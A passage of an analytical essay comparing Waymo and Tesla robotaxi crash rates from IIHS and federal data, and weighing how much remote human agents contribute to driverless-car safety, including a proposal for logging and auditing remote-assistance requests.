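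The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal crash reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes during manual driving and incidents off public roads, which left 736 crashes. Setting aside the cost of expensive sensors, they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of them. That group included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

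TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because the Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes, random variation means the true rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small.

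This is good evidence that Waymo's advantage does not come from its choice of method. The evidence is less independent than it looks, though, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions. The IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calls for a better federal monitoring system. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

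Counting crashes more carefully can also make a company's rivals look safer. In January 2026 Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles, nine times as often as human drivers, even with a monitor on board each one. But the estimate compared every contact Tesla had reported with only those human crashes that were reported to police. If 22% of Tesla's contacts were serious enough to be reported to police, its rate would be one per 250,000 miles. The human rate of one per 500,000 miles also seems to count each crash once, regardless of how many vehicles were involved. Counted per vehicle, the national rate is about one per 300,000 miles.

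With these rough corrections, the ninefold gap almost disappears. The result is still unimpressive, since it suggests that Tesla's software and a monitor together were about as safe as one ordinary driver. The newer reports don't yet show how the cars perform without a monitor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in the federal data, with a median speed of 1 mph. Some of those cars had a monitor on board, but Tesla's published mileage excludes monitored trips, so dividing the reports by that mileage would not give a valid crash rate.

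### What does reliance on people prove?

Remote agents were available for all of Waymo's miles, so its crash record reflects cars and agents together. That record is consistent with very different estimates of how much the agents contribute.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies hide their remote operations because openness "would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are". She told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that people would see how far away truly autonomous vehicles are if they knew how often staff stepped in. Koopman expects people to have "a role to play in the behaviour of the vehicles", and therefore in safety, for the foreseeable future, because no system can anticipate every situation. Waymo maintains that its agents advise the vehicles and do not drive them.

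These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose Waymo's cars needed a person's decision once every 10,000 miles. The cars drive more than four million miles a week, so the agents would make over 400 decisions in that time, and the Austin decision shows that a single wrong answer can send a car past a loading school bus. Koopman would be right, and so would Waymo in saying that its agents advise. Cummings would be wrong, because a car that drives 10,000 miles between hard decisions is highly capable.

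Her claim depends on a number that the companies have not published. This is weak evidence that she is right, since a company with an impressive figure has a reason to publish it, and Waymo is quick to publish its crash data. But Waymo also objects to raw request counts, which gives it another reason not to publish the number.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, finds five cases in federal crash reports in which Tesla's remote operators intervened, and questions whether the cars are Level 4. Five crashes cannot show how often remote staff help on ordinary trips. They also don't settle whether the cars are Level 4, which depends on whether the cars could have reached a safe stop without human help.

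Request logs would give better evidence. For each request an agent answered, a company could record what the software would have chosen, what the agent answered and what the car then did. Engineers could replay the cases where the agent and the software disagreed. Suppose agents answered 1,000 requests. In 900 they confirmed the car's own choice, in 80 they got a car moving that would otherwise have waited safely, and in 20 they stopped a car from doing something dangerous.

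The 900 cases would support Waymo's description of human help as a second opinion. The 80 would show how much the service depends on people to keep running, and Cummings's argument would be strong if they occurred every few miles but weak if they occurred every few thousand. The 20 would be examples of the safety role that Koopman expects to last. Any answers that turned a safe choice into a dangerous one, as in Austin, would need to be counted separately.

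The totals would have to come with the miles driven, the type of street and the software version, or a company could improve its totals by moving to easier roads. A stricter check would withhold the agents' answers for a day in one small area and count how many cars got stuck, with crews ready to collect them. Waymo has already let TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme. An auditor with the same access could publish the totals and keep individual cases confidential, which would answer most of the objection about trade secrets.
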